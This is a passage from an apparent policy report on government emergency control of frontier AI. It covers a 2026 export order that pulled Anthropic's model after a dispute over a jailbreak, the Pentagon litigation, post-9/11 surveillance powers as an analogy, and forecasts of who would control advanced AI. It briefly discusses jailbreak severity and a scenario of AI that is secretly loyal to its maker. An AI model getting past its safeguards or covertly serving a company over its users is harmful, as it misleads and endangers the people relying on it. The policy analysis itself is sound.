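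Anthropic also said that testers, including some from the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and thought that holding every developer to the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

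The two sides may have been describing the same demonstration. Defenders repair the same flaws in code that attackers use to break in, so a result that seemed routine to Anthropic could have alarmed an intelligence official. Anthropic had warned in April that this kind of model was too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to take any jailbreak seriously. But the officials published no evidence for Sacks's more frightening description, and Rozenshtein cites reports that they had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

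The outcome of the dispute does not show who was right. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic made promises about monitoring and cooperation, which would make sense whether the flaw was minor or Anthropic had fixed a serious one. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced in its *Newsroom* that it was proposing an industry-wide method for scoring jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. No such method existed in June, when officials and the company argued about severity with the model already on sale.

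### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The department normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. Officials can skip those steps by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once.

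The department has used these letters fairly often to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because the order applied to every foreign national in the world.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick had cited two legal grounds, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials require a license for exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second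 ground odd because it covers only a short list of countries, while the order also shut out Canadians.

A more basic doubt is whether remote use is an export at all. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the person receives only an answer. The export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if officials already had that power.

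The government's best reply is probably that foreign companies with access can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation, which might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review questions this argument by comparing distillation to object code, the version of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from object code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude it. If officials can tolerate that risk, the similar risk of distillation is a weak reason to treat chatbot access as an export.

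Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they would help someone build a cyber weapon. This could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to catch them, which the two sides disputed. The government would have had a stronger case if it had restricted only the weights. But that order would have affected few people besides Anthropic's foreign employees, and might have locked out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

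Rozenshtein thought the order was at least legally plausible, and the Harvard Law Review called its basis "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn it. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court little time to decide. An official who wants to use the same kind of letter again therefore has a practical precedent, though no judge had approved it by the time the order ended.

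### Sanctions and the Defense Production Act

The government could also try to cut off foreign users through sanctions law. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency can forbid Americans to do business with particular foreigners, and the Treasury already bans providing some cloud services to Russia. Such a ban comes closer to covering remote use of a model than the export rules do. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from these bans, and an AI model's answers might qualify. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review concludes that sanctions would have been an even weaker legal basis for the June order.

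Export controls and sanctions can keep a company from serving people, while the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders for national defense. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to obtain its models without the company's restrictions on military use. He did not carry out the threat, and it is doubtful whether the act can make a company supply a product on terms it has never offered anyone.

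If it can, a president could combine the two powers, using an export letter to take a model away from the public, as happened in June, and the production act to keep it running for the government. The company would still own the model and hold its weights, but only officials and the customers they approved could use it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The export order arrived months into a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, during which Hegseth made his threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to concede,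 saying that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was labeling the company a supply chain risk. He also forbade defense contractors to do any business with it, including non-military business. In court, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government typically reserves this label for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

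The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It mostly won in California, where the judge ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, and that Hegseth had broken the law he was using. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The judge found this hard to reconcile with Hegseth's earlier threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

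The other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

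On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

These cases help show how much courts could do in an AI crisis. The final rulings took about six months, and a company whose best model is offline cannot wait that long. In June, Anthropic negotiated and a customer sued. Courts can issue temporary orders much sooner, but only one of the two courts granted Anthropic's request. The California judge issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, less than three weeks after the company sued. The Washington court refused in April to suspend the other supply chain label while it considered the case. It did not want to supervise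 how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Many judges would probably be at least as reluctant to interfere after an AI-enabled attack.

### Whether companies still need permission

The June order is over, but it may have left AI companies in the habit of asking the government before they release a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that it did. It argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The president promised in the executive order that review would be voluntary. Ten days later, his administration took two models away from the public. After that, OpenAI could hardly treat a request to limit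 GPT-5.6 as optional, and it waited for what Axios called a "green light" from officials. The government thus influenced who could use the model first and when everyone else could.

The center accepts that the government sometimes needs to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Anthropic similarly. It is more worried about what a president could do in secret. In one hypothetical case, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and give it early access to a model while refusing the Democrats. In another, they hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The public would have no reliable way to find out about abuses like these.

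The administration says it has created no licensing system. Its framework is voluntary, and in the executive order Trump disclaims any mandatory one and boasts of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of his predecessor. A Commerce Department spokesman presented the June negotiations as a way to protect security while keeping America in the lead. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported another sign of restraint, an exemption that would leave part of the industry outside the review.

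Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the framework is secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that when officials announced in early August that it was finished, they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it, while the government had largely left out open-source developers. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the center's analysis, so the two articles give one critic's view.

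Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the export controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On the same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, so at least some security officials still saw a danger.

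In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was more explicit, vowing to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic over the military contract and written the memo justifying the company's supply chain label. He was now also a member of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The Commerce Department, which issues export controls, does not answer to him, but a company that heard his threat would be unwise to treat the government's next request as voluntary.

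Some evidence points the other way. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on September 1 Anthropic made an improved model, Fable 5.1, generally available, while limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. So whatever review now exists has not kept very capable models from the public. But a licensing authority that approves most applications still has the power to refuse them. Better evidence would be a company that ignored a request to delay a model and suffered no penalty. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request in June, and the export order followed. OpenAI complied and received clearance within two weeks.

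De facto licensing therefore fairly describes what happened between June and July, and probably the months since. This control is persistent but not well entrenched, because it depends on an executive order that the next president could revoke, a legal theory that a court could reject, and companies' fear of an administration that will leave office. Congress could also limit such orders, as the center recommends.

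### One company and no victims

The June order is an imperfect guide to what would happen in a crisis, mainly because nobody had died. Anthropic had not received any report of a jailbreak that led to harm. Lutnick could lift the controls in return for promises without having to face victims' families or explain why the government had let a lethal product back on the market. After a disaster, officials would be much more afraid of a second one, so they would probably keep a model offline for longer than 18 days.

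The feud with Anthropic could make the order misleading in the other direction. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have acted faster than they would have against a friendlier company. They also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that the feud is not the whole explanation, though they did not order OpenAI to do so.

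The order also applied only to Anthropic, whose customers could use its older models or switch to a competitor, so the economy could function without Fable 5 for a few weeks. Shutting down every frontier model would do far more damage and give the whole industry a reason to resist. On the other hand, Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to settle, since it had just filed confidentially to go public and investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick agreement, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI.

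Anthropic kept its weights, staff and computing power throughout, and the government gained only a veto. Even that was a lot of power over foreign customers, who had no vote and little chance of influencing the decision. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own.

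## What surveillance powers after 9/11 show about emergency control

The June order lasted only 18 days, but the incident behind it had killed nobody. The surveillance powers the US government took after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, are better evidence of what happens after a disaster. Some have ended and others have become permanent. Leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries have also revealed a lot about how the secret ones worked.

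### The ratchet

The best-known account of why emergency powers last is the economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which covers the US government during the two world wars and the Great Depression. Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, summarizes the theory in five stages. Government grows at its normal pace until a crisis leads citizens to demand that it "do something". It then expands quickly, peaks, and partly retreats. Finally, it resumes normal growth, but from a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis, and this difference is called the ratchet. During World War II, for example, the US rationed gasoline and began withholding income tax from paychecks. Rationing ended soon after the war, but employers still withhold the tax.

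Higgs cared less about the size of government than about what it was allowed to do. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, report that the federal workforce grew from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The population more than doubled, so by this measure the federal government shrank relative to the country. But a new power to read people's email would hardly change the size of the workforce. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), a History News Network blog post, Higgs complained that other economists looked only at spending and missed the habits that a crisis leaves behind. His example was the men who ran the American war effort in the 1940s, acquired a taste for power, and then directed foreign policy for decades.

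In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Posner and Vermeule criticized a legal version of the theory, in which every emergency leaves the president stronger and citizens with fewer protections. They objected that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets emergency powers rise but stops them from falling. Legislators who grant a power can take it back, and if they know such powers tend to stick, they should hesitate to grant them. Posner and Vermeule thought that long-term changes in technology and population explained the growth of presidential power better than emergencies did. Vermeule (2008) added that a sensible legislature would give the president some extra authority after a terrorist attack, so the question is whether presidents get more than that.

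These are good objections to just counting the powers that survived. Answering them requires finding out what kept each power in place.

### The PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, about six weeks after the attacks. Congress set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Other parts never had an expiry date, including one that made it easier for the FBI to demand telephone and financial records without a judge's approval.

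The two provisions that remained temporary were Section 206, which let wiretaps follow a suspect from phone to phone, and Section 215, which let the FBI seek a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. Before 2001, the FBI could seek such orders only for the records of transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Edward Liu, 2021) lists six extensions before June 2015, lasting from about five weeks to four years. The provisions then lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them with new limits.

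These surveillance powers expired again on March 15, 2020. This surprised the law firm Wiley, which noted in *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) that Congress had usually extended such powers while it debated reforms. According to the digital rights group EFF, the House had passed a three-year extension with modest reforms, but the two chambers couldn't agree on a bill. In May, President Trump, who was angry that the FBI had spied on one of his former campaign advisers, threatened to veto a later version, and the House gave up on it.

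Even this expiry was incomplete, because the old powers still apply to investigations that began before the deadline and to offenses that may have taken place before it. An investigation of a terrorist group can stay open for decades, so the FBI could keep using Section 215 long after it officially lapsed.

### Wiretapping without warrants

Congress debated the PATRIOT Act in public, but the president had already approved a more drastic program in secret. Since 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) had generally required agencies to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for national security reasons. After the attacks, the CIA's director asked Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, whether his agency could do more. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority. When asked what he would do with greater authority, he gave a list.

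Bush approved the new program on October 4, according to the NSA Inspector General. The NSA could now intercept messages into and out of the United States without a court order if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group.

The program was formally temporary. According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), Bush had to renew it about every 45 days, and each time he found that an extraordinary emergency still existed. CIA analysts wrote a new threat assessment for every renewal, at first without knowing what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally given to him by a senior White House official, recommending that the program continue. This process was very unlikely to lead to a finding that the emergency was over.

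Other safeguards were just as weak. The Justice Department drafted its first legal opinion specifically about the program only after Bush had authorized it, according to the same report, quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report* (2009). Officials briefed members of Congress 17 times before the public learned of the program. Hayden said none of them had urged him to stop, Benson and Frieden (2009) reported for CNN.

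In March 2004, new leaders at the Justice Department decided that part of the program was illegal and refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. He agreed to changes only when several senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The public knew none of this until The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request.

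After the program was exposed, the surveillance continued under a new legal basis. In January 2007 the administration put the program under the special court. When a judge there was stricter than the administration had hoped, it went to Congress, which passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one, the FISA Amendments Act, in July 2008. The new law allowed much of the same collection with more supervision. A year later the inspectors general reported that most of the intelligence officials they interviewed had trouble naming specific successes that the original program had directly contributed to.

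### What the telephone companies got

The NSA needed help from the companies that owned the cables. Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel in 2001 and later attorney general, told the Inspectors General that it was important for the companies' staff to know that the attorney general had approved the program. Qwest refused to hand over customers' calling records without a court order, but other companies gave the government enough help to carry on.

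After the program was exposed in 2005, customers filed dozens of lawsuits against AT&T and other companies. The 2008 law gave the companies retroactive immunity. A court had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written assurance, correct or not, that the president had authorized the program and that officials had found it lawful. A judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld most of that decision in 2011.

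Immunity closed off one of the best ways to find out what the program had done, because the companies never had to hand over evidence or defend themselves at trial. Companies also learned from it that the safest response to a doubtful request in an emergency is to get a written assurance and comply. When Yahoo refused an order under the 2007 law and challenged it in court, the government proposed to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008, but the proceedings were so secret that the public did not learn which company was involved for another five years.

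### Everyone's telephone records

The secret program also collected records of Americans' domestic calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and durations. In May 2006 the special court accepted this as a use of Section 215. The government argued that the records of everyone's calls were relevant to terrorism investigations because some of the records would be useful. The court then renewed its permission about every 90 days.

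Senators on the intelligence committee knew about the program but could not legally describe it to voters. In March 2013 one of them, Ron Wyden, asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. The director said no, then added "not wittingly".

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the order that the court had issued to Verizon that June. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York also ruled that the law had never allowed it.

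Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a month later, and bulk collection ended that November. From then on, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to request those connected with a suspect. Even this smaller program gave the NSA records it wasn't entitled to, and the agency stopped using the program in 2019. By the time Section 215 lapsed in 2020, intelligence officials had little reason to fight for its most controversial use.

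### Section 702

Section 702, the central part of the 2008 law, has done much better. It lets agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The special court approves the general procedures once a year. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to a target, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

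Congress renewed Section 702 of FISA in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The government estimated that it had about 89,000 foreign targets under the law in 2013, and anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the estimate for 2025 as 349,823. But FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, as the bureau and then Congress tightened the rules.

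Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after the House voted down an extension the day before the deadline. This was the first lapse since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's decision to put Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had been a mortgage official, briefly in charge of the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

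The surveillance continued anyway, because the special court had approved another year of collection in March and a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, which is thought to be on March 17, 2027. Companies must still obey those orders and keep their immunity for doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators had asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. If the president signed one, the program would rest on presidential authority, as it did in 2001.

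Supporters also want to revive the law before the new Congress meets in January. One Republican senator proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that next year's Congress would approve only "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Negotiators had not settled the question by mid-November. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally again need a separate order for each target when they collect from American companies. That would almost fully restore the rules of 2001, a larger reversal than the ratchet theory predicts.

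### The emergency that presidents keep renewing

On September 14, 2001, Bush declared a national emergency because of the attacks. The declaration does not authorize surveillance. Presidents have used it mainly to call up reservists and keep more officers in the military than the law normally allows. It ends each year unless the president renews it, and by September 2025 four presidents had renewed it a total of 24 times. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

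A president can renew the emergency just by issuing a short notice, and hardly anyone outside the military feels the effects, so letting it end brings little benefit. A president who let it end might also be blamed for the next attack.

| Power | Created | Exposed | Narrowed | Ended or still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 temporary PATRIOT Act provisions | October 2001 | Public from the start | Some changes in 2006 | Permanent since 2006 |
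| Sections 206 and 215 | October 2001 | Public, but not the secret use of Section 215 | 2006 and 2015 | Lapsed in March 2020, except for older cases |
| Wiretapping on the president's authority | October 2001 | December 2005 | 2004 | Moved under the court in January 2007, then replaced by new laws |
| Bulk telephone records | October 2001, under Section 215 from 2006 | June 2013 | 2014 | Ended in November 2015 |
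| Section 702 | July 2008 | Public law, but details leaked in June 2013 | 2018 and 2024 | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 |
| National emergency | September 2001 | Public from the start | Never | Renewed yearly, most recently confirmed in September 2025 |

### Why some powers ended and others did not

The difference between Section 215 and Section 702 is part of the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule asked for. Intelligence agencies came to depend on Section 702. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported for NPR that, by the government's count, it supplies information for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. A legislator who votes to end such a power has to ignore officials who warn that people will die. The Section 215 bulk telephone records program had no comparable successes, so members of Congress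 could oppose it with much less fear of being blamed for an attack.

But usefulness to agencies can also be a sign that a power is worth having. The oversight board condemned the telephone program in January 2014, but that July it reported that Section 702 was valuable and its core lawful. So Section 702's long life is weak evidence that Congress gave the president more power than a sensible legislature would. The bulk telephone program is stronger evidence, because it lasted 14 years despite achieving very little.

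Secrecy explains much of that delay. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the challengers could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Four months later, Snowden leaked an order from the telephone program that named Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the government had its records, and the appeals court could then rule on whether the program was legal.

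Congress usually extended surveillance powers that had expiry dates, but supporters had to win a vote each time. They failed in 2020 and 2026 because enough politicians had come to distrust the people who would use the powers. Trump distrusted the FBI in 2020, and Democrats distrusted Trump in 2026. The post-9/11 national emergency also expires unless it is renewed each year, but the president can renew it without a vote in Congress.

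### People who refused or talked

People inside the government or the companies prompted many of the corrections to these programs. The officials who threatened to resign in 2004 forced Bush to change the wiretapping program. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told The New York Times about the program, and the paper exposed it in 2005. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that the company had a secret room in San Francisco where the NSA could copy internet traffic. Without Snowden's disclosures, the oversight board and the appeals court probably would not have reviewed the telephone program when they did.

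Insiders could expose the surveillance programs only because the programs needed lawyers, technicians and analysts. A government that used AI for the same work might not need them. Insiders were also an unreliable safeguard. Thousands of people knew something about these programs and stayed silent, and those who talked took large risks. The FBI raided Tamm's house, and Snowden fled to Russia to avoid prosecution.

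Some corrections happened without a leak. Official reviews found many improper FBI searches under Section 702, and the special court published opinions criticizing them. However, these reviews depend on the government tolerating them. In January 2025 Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to do most of its official work. Official accounts can also be slow to reach the public. The Justice Department's inspector general finished its full report on the wiretapping program in 2009 but released a partly declassified version only in 2015, after The New York Times sued for it.

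### How far the comparison applies to AI

Surveillance is an imperfect analogy for AI. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn against fitting AI into categories made for older technologies, because some AI systems now make important decisions themselves. A telephone record, by contrast, does nothing until somebody uses it. Officials who control a frontier model could use it to do work as well as to gather information, so they might defend that control even harder than they have defended Section 702.

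The differences in ownership and commercial stakes matter most when the government takes a model off the market. A telephone company could copy its customers' messages for the NSA without their noticing, and it lost nothing unless someone disclosed the copying. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, it lost sales immediately and had to explain to its customers what had happened. Bloomberg published the government's letter within four days. Shutting down a popular model is therefore much harder to hide than a wiretap, and companies and customers have strong reasons to oppose it from the first day.

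Other kinds of control over AI are more like wiretapping. The voluntary framework that followed the June executive order gives officials early access to new models, which doesn't interrupt anyone's service. If an intelligence agency used that access to find flaws in foreign software, it could soon depend on having the access. A secret demand for a copy of a model's weights would resemble wiretapping even more, because the company could keep selling the model and the public might never find out. If the company worried about lawsuits, the government could offer it immunity, as it did for the telephone companies.

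Company cooperation can outlast a crisis even without secrecy. Hall and Yonk describe research by Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March on Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The government kept funding the vaccines after the emergency ended, which Denkyirah and March take as a sign that the partnerships had become entrenched. This is a weak example of a ratchet, since people were still catching the virus. Still, companies may want an emergency arrangement to continue if the government is paying.

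AI also develops much faster than surveillance did. The public learned about the wiretapping after four years and about the bulk telephone records after nearly 12, which is longer than large language models have existed. A government that secretly kept the best models to itself for even four years could gain an enormous advantage before anyone could object. But a frontier model may be obsolete within months, so an order restricting one model would soon matter little. Officials would have to extend their control to each new model, and each extension would give companies another chance to resist.

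The most troubling similarity is that neither emergency has an obvious end. Presidents could always find that terrorists still posed a threat, and officials will always be able to point to a more capable AI model on the way. Competition with China could make an AI emergency even harder to end. Hall and Yonk also summarize a study by Yonk and Alec Stamm of US–China relations since the 1970s, which found that each government's expansion of its powers created a new crisis for the other, making it harder for either to pull back. In AI, though, the same competition gives Washington a reason to let American companies keep selling their models, so it is more likely to prolong the government's early access to new models than a ban on using them.

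## Who would take control, according to forecasts and crisis exercises

After 9/11, the president authorized new surveillance, the NSA carried it out, and telephone companies supplied the data. An AI crisis might also divide control among several organizations, or give most of it to one. In the United States, the main candidates are the White House, the military and intelligence agencies, a civilian department such as Commerce or Energy, and a single AI company that the government favors.

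### How a crisis would favor each candidate

The White House has the advantage in the first days, because only the president can make several agencies act together. Trump's Super Intelligence Force already brings together some of the necessary officials. But the White House has a small staff and no laboratories or data centers of its own. It would have to ask an agency or a company to examine a dangerous model, and whoever did that work would soon know far more about the model than the president's advisers.

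The military and intelligence agencies would gain most from an attack that officials blamed on a foreign government, or from the discovery of a capability that officials wanted to keep secret. They have large budgets, secure buildings and long experience working in secret. Without a crisis, though, the Pentagon has found it hard to make an AI company obey. When it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, traders cut their prediction of the company's IPO value from about $550 billion to $475 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The prediction was rising again a day or two later.

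A civilian department would be the natural choice to take control after an accident that looked like a product failure. The Commerce Department administers export rules and houses CAISI, the government's AI testing center, while the Energy Department has national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers. But both departments lack people who understand frontier models. CNAS (2025), a Washington defense think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies. IFP, which works on innovation policy, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune, or about $84 million every 16 hours.

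Financial trouble could also favor a civilian department, if the government followed Schneier and Sanders and turned failing AI companies into national laboratories.

A single company could gain control if officials shut down its competitors after an accident but let it keep operating, perhaps because they needed its models for defense. A company that already had a financial tie to the government would have an advantage. OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed that the government take 5% of the company, according to the CFR discussion of a public stake. If the government did so, it would own part of OpenAI while deciding whether to restrict Anthropic and Google after a crisis.

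A company might also become powerful without official help, or influence the government by supplying it with AI that is secretly loyal to the company. Forecasters do not think this is very likely. In early 2025, 55 forecasters gave a 10% chance on Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024). By November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 6% chance that one AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI.

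These routes can combine. The Commerce Department issues export controls, but in October a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, threatened to use them against uncooperative AI companies. In a crisis, the department that issues an order might have less influence over it than another department does.

### A workshop on who will build advanced AI

The most careful forecast comes from a three-hour online workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran in 2025 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. They describe it in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Of the 26 people they invited, 11 came. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy whose backgrounds included the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and AI companies.

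Participants had to imagine that someone in the US had developed AIR-10, an AI system that would make research on AI algorithms ten times faster, by the end of 2035. The question was whether a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system.

A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether and when to start or stop developing the system, acquired the finished model, and was free to use it as it liked. A project would not qualify if the president got daily reports on the training run and could halt it, but the company kept the model. Nor would it qualify if a company developed the model independently and a law entitled the government to a copy. Much of what Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalization would therefore count as private development.

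The participants' average estimate was 34%. They divided it among five forms:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from the start | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

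The last two forms, the only ones that involve open coercion, make up about a fifth of the total. Four participants thought the government would favor a group of laboratories because it would not want to pick a winner, which also counts against the favored-company route. Four thought government laboratories were too far behind industry to catch up in time.

If a government-led project succeeded, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it, leaving 54% for a civilian agency. Multiplying by the 34% chance that such a project succeeds gives roughly 16% for military or intelligence control and 18% for civilian control. Participants who favored the military cited its budget and said national security would be the main reason for such a project. One participant noted that military control might exclude the foreign researchers on whom the leading companies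 depend.

The estimates were very uncertain. Each participant gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer an ideal forecaster would give with all the available information, and the average range was 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave the government-led project a 40% chance, and the professional forecasters gave it 28%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also cite a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave only a 13% chance of a government project developing "transformative AI".

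Participants also saw a list of 35 past American innovations, sorted into five groups. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of those that spread through the whole economy, and 23% of the earlier AI developments. A statistical model that gave the groups equal weight predicted a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10, with a range of 21% to 88%.

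Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of this history, but only slightly. They had reason to be cautious, because the result depends heavily on whether frontier AI is more like the atomic bomb or more like earlier AI, and a list of past cases cannot settle that. None of the 35 innovations had moved from a private laboratory to a government one midway, so these cases give little support for the kind of takeover people often imagine after a disaster.

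One workshop participant suggested that a sudden disaster could lead to nationalization. Another replied that the government would already know what the companies were doing, so it would not be surprised. That is a good answer if the shock is a technical breakthrough, but officials can follow a company's research closely and still not foresee an accident or an attack. Five participants thought an adversary with very advanced AI would make legal compulsion more likely, and no other reason had as many supporters.

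The question also leaves out what may be the most likely kind of emergency control. Three participants thought the government would probably acquire an important system only after a company had built it, which the definition excludes. The order of June 2026 would not have counted either, since the government neither directed Anthropic's research nor took its models. The 34% therefore estimates only the chance that the government would run the decisive project, and the chance that it would control such a project's results in some other way has to be added.

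### Predictions of a government takeover

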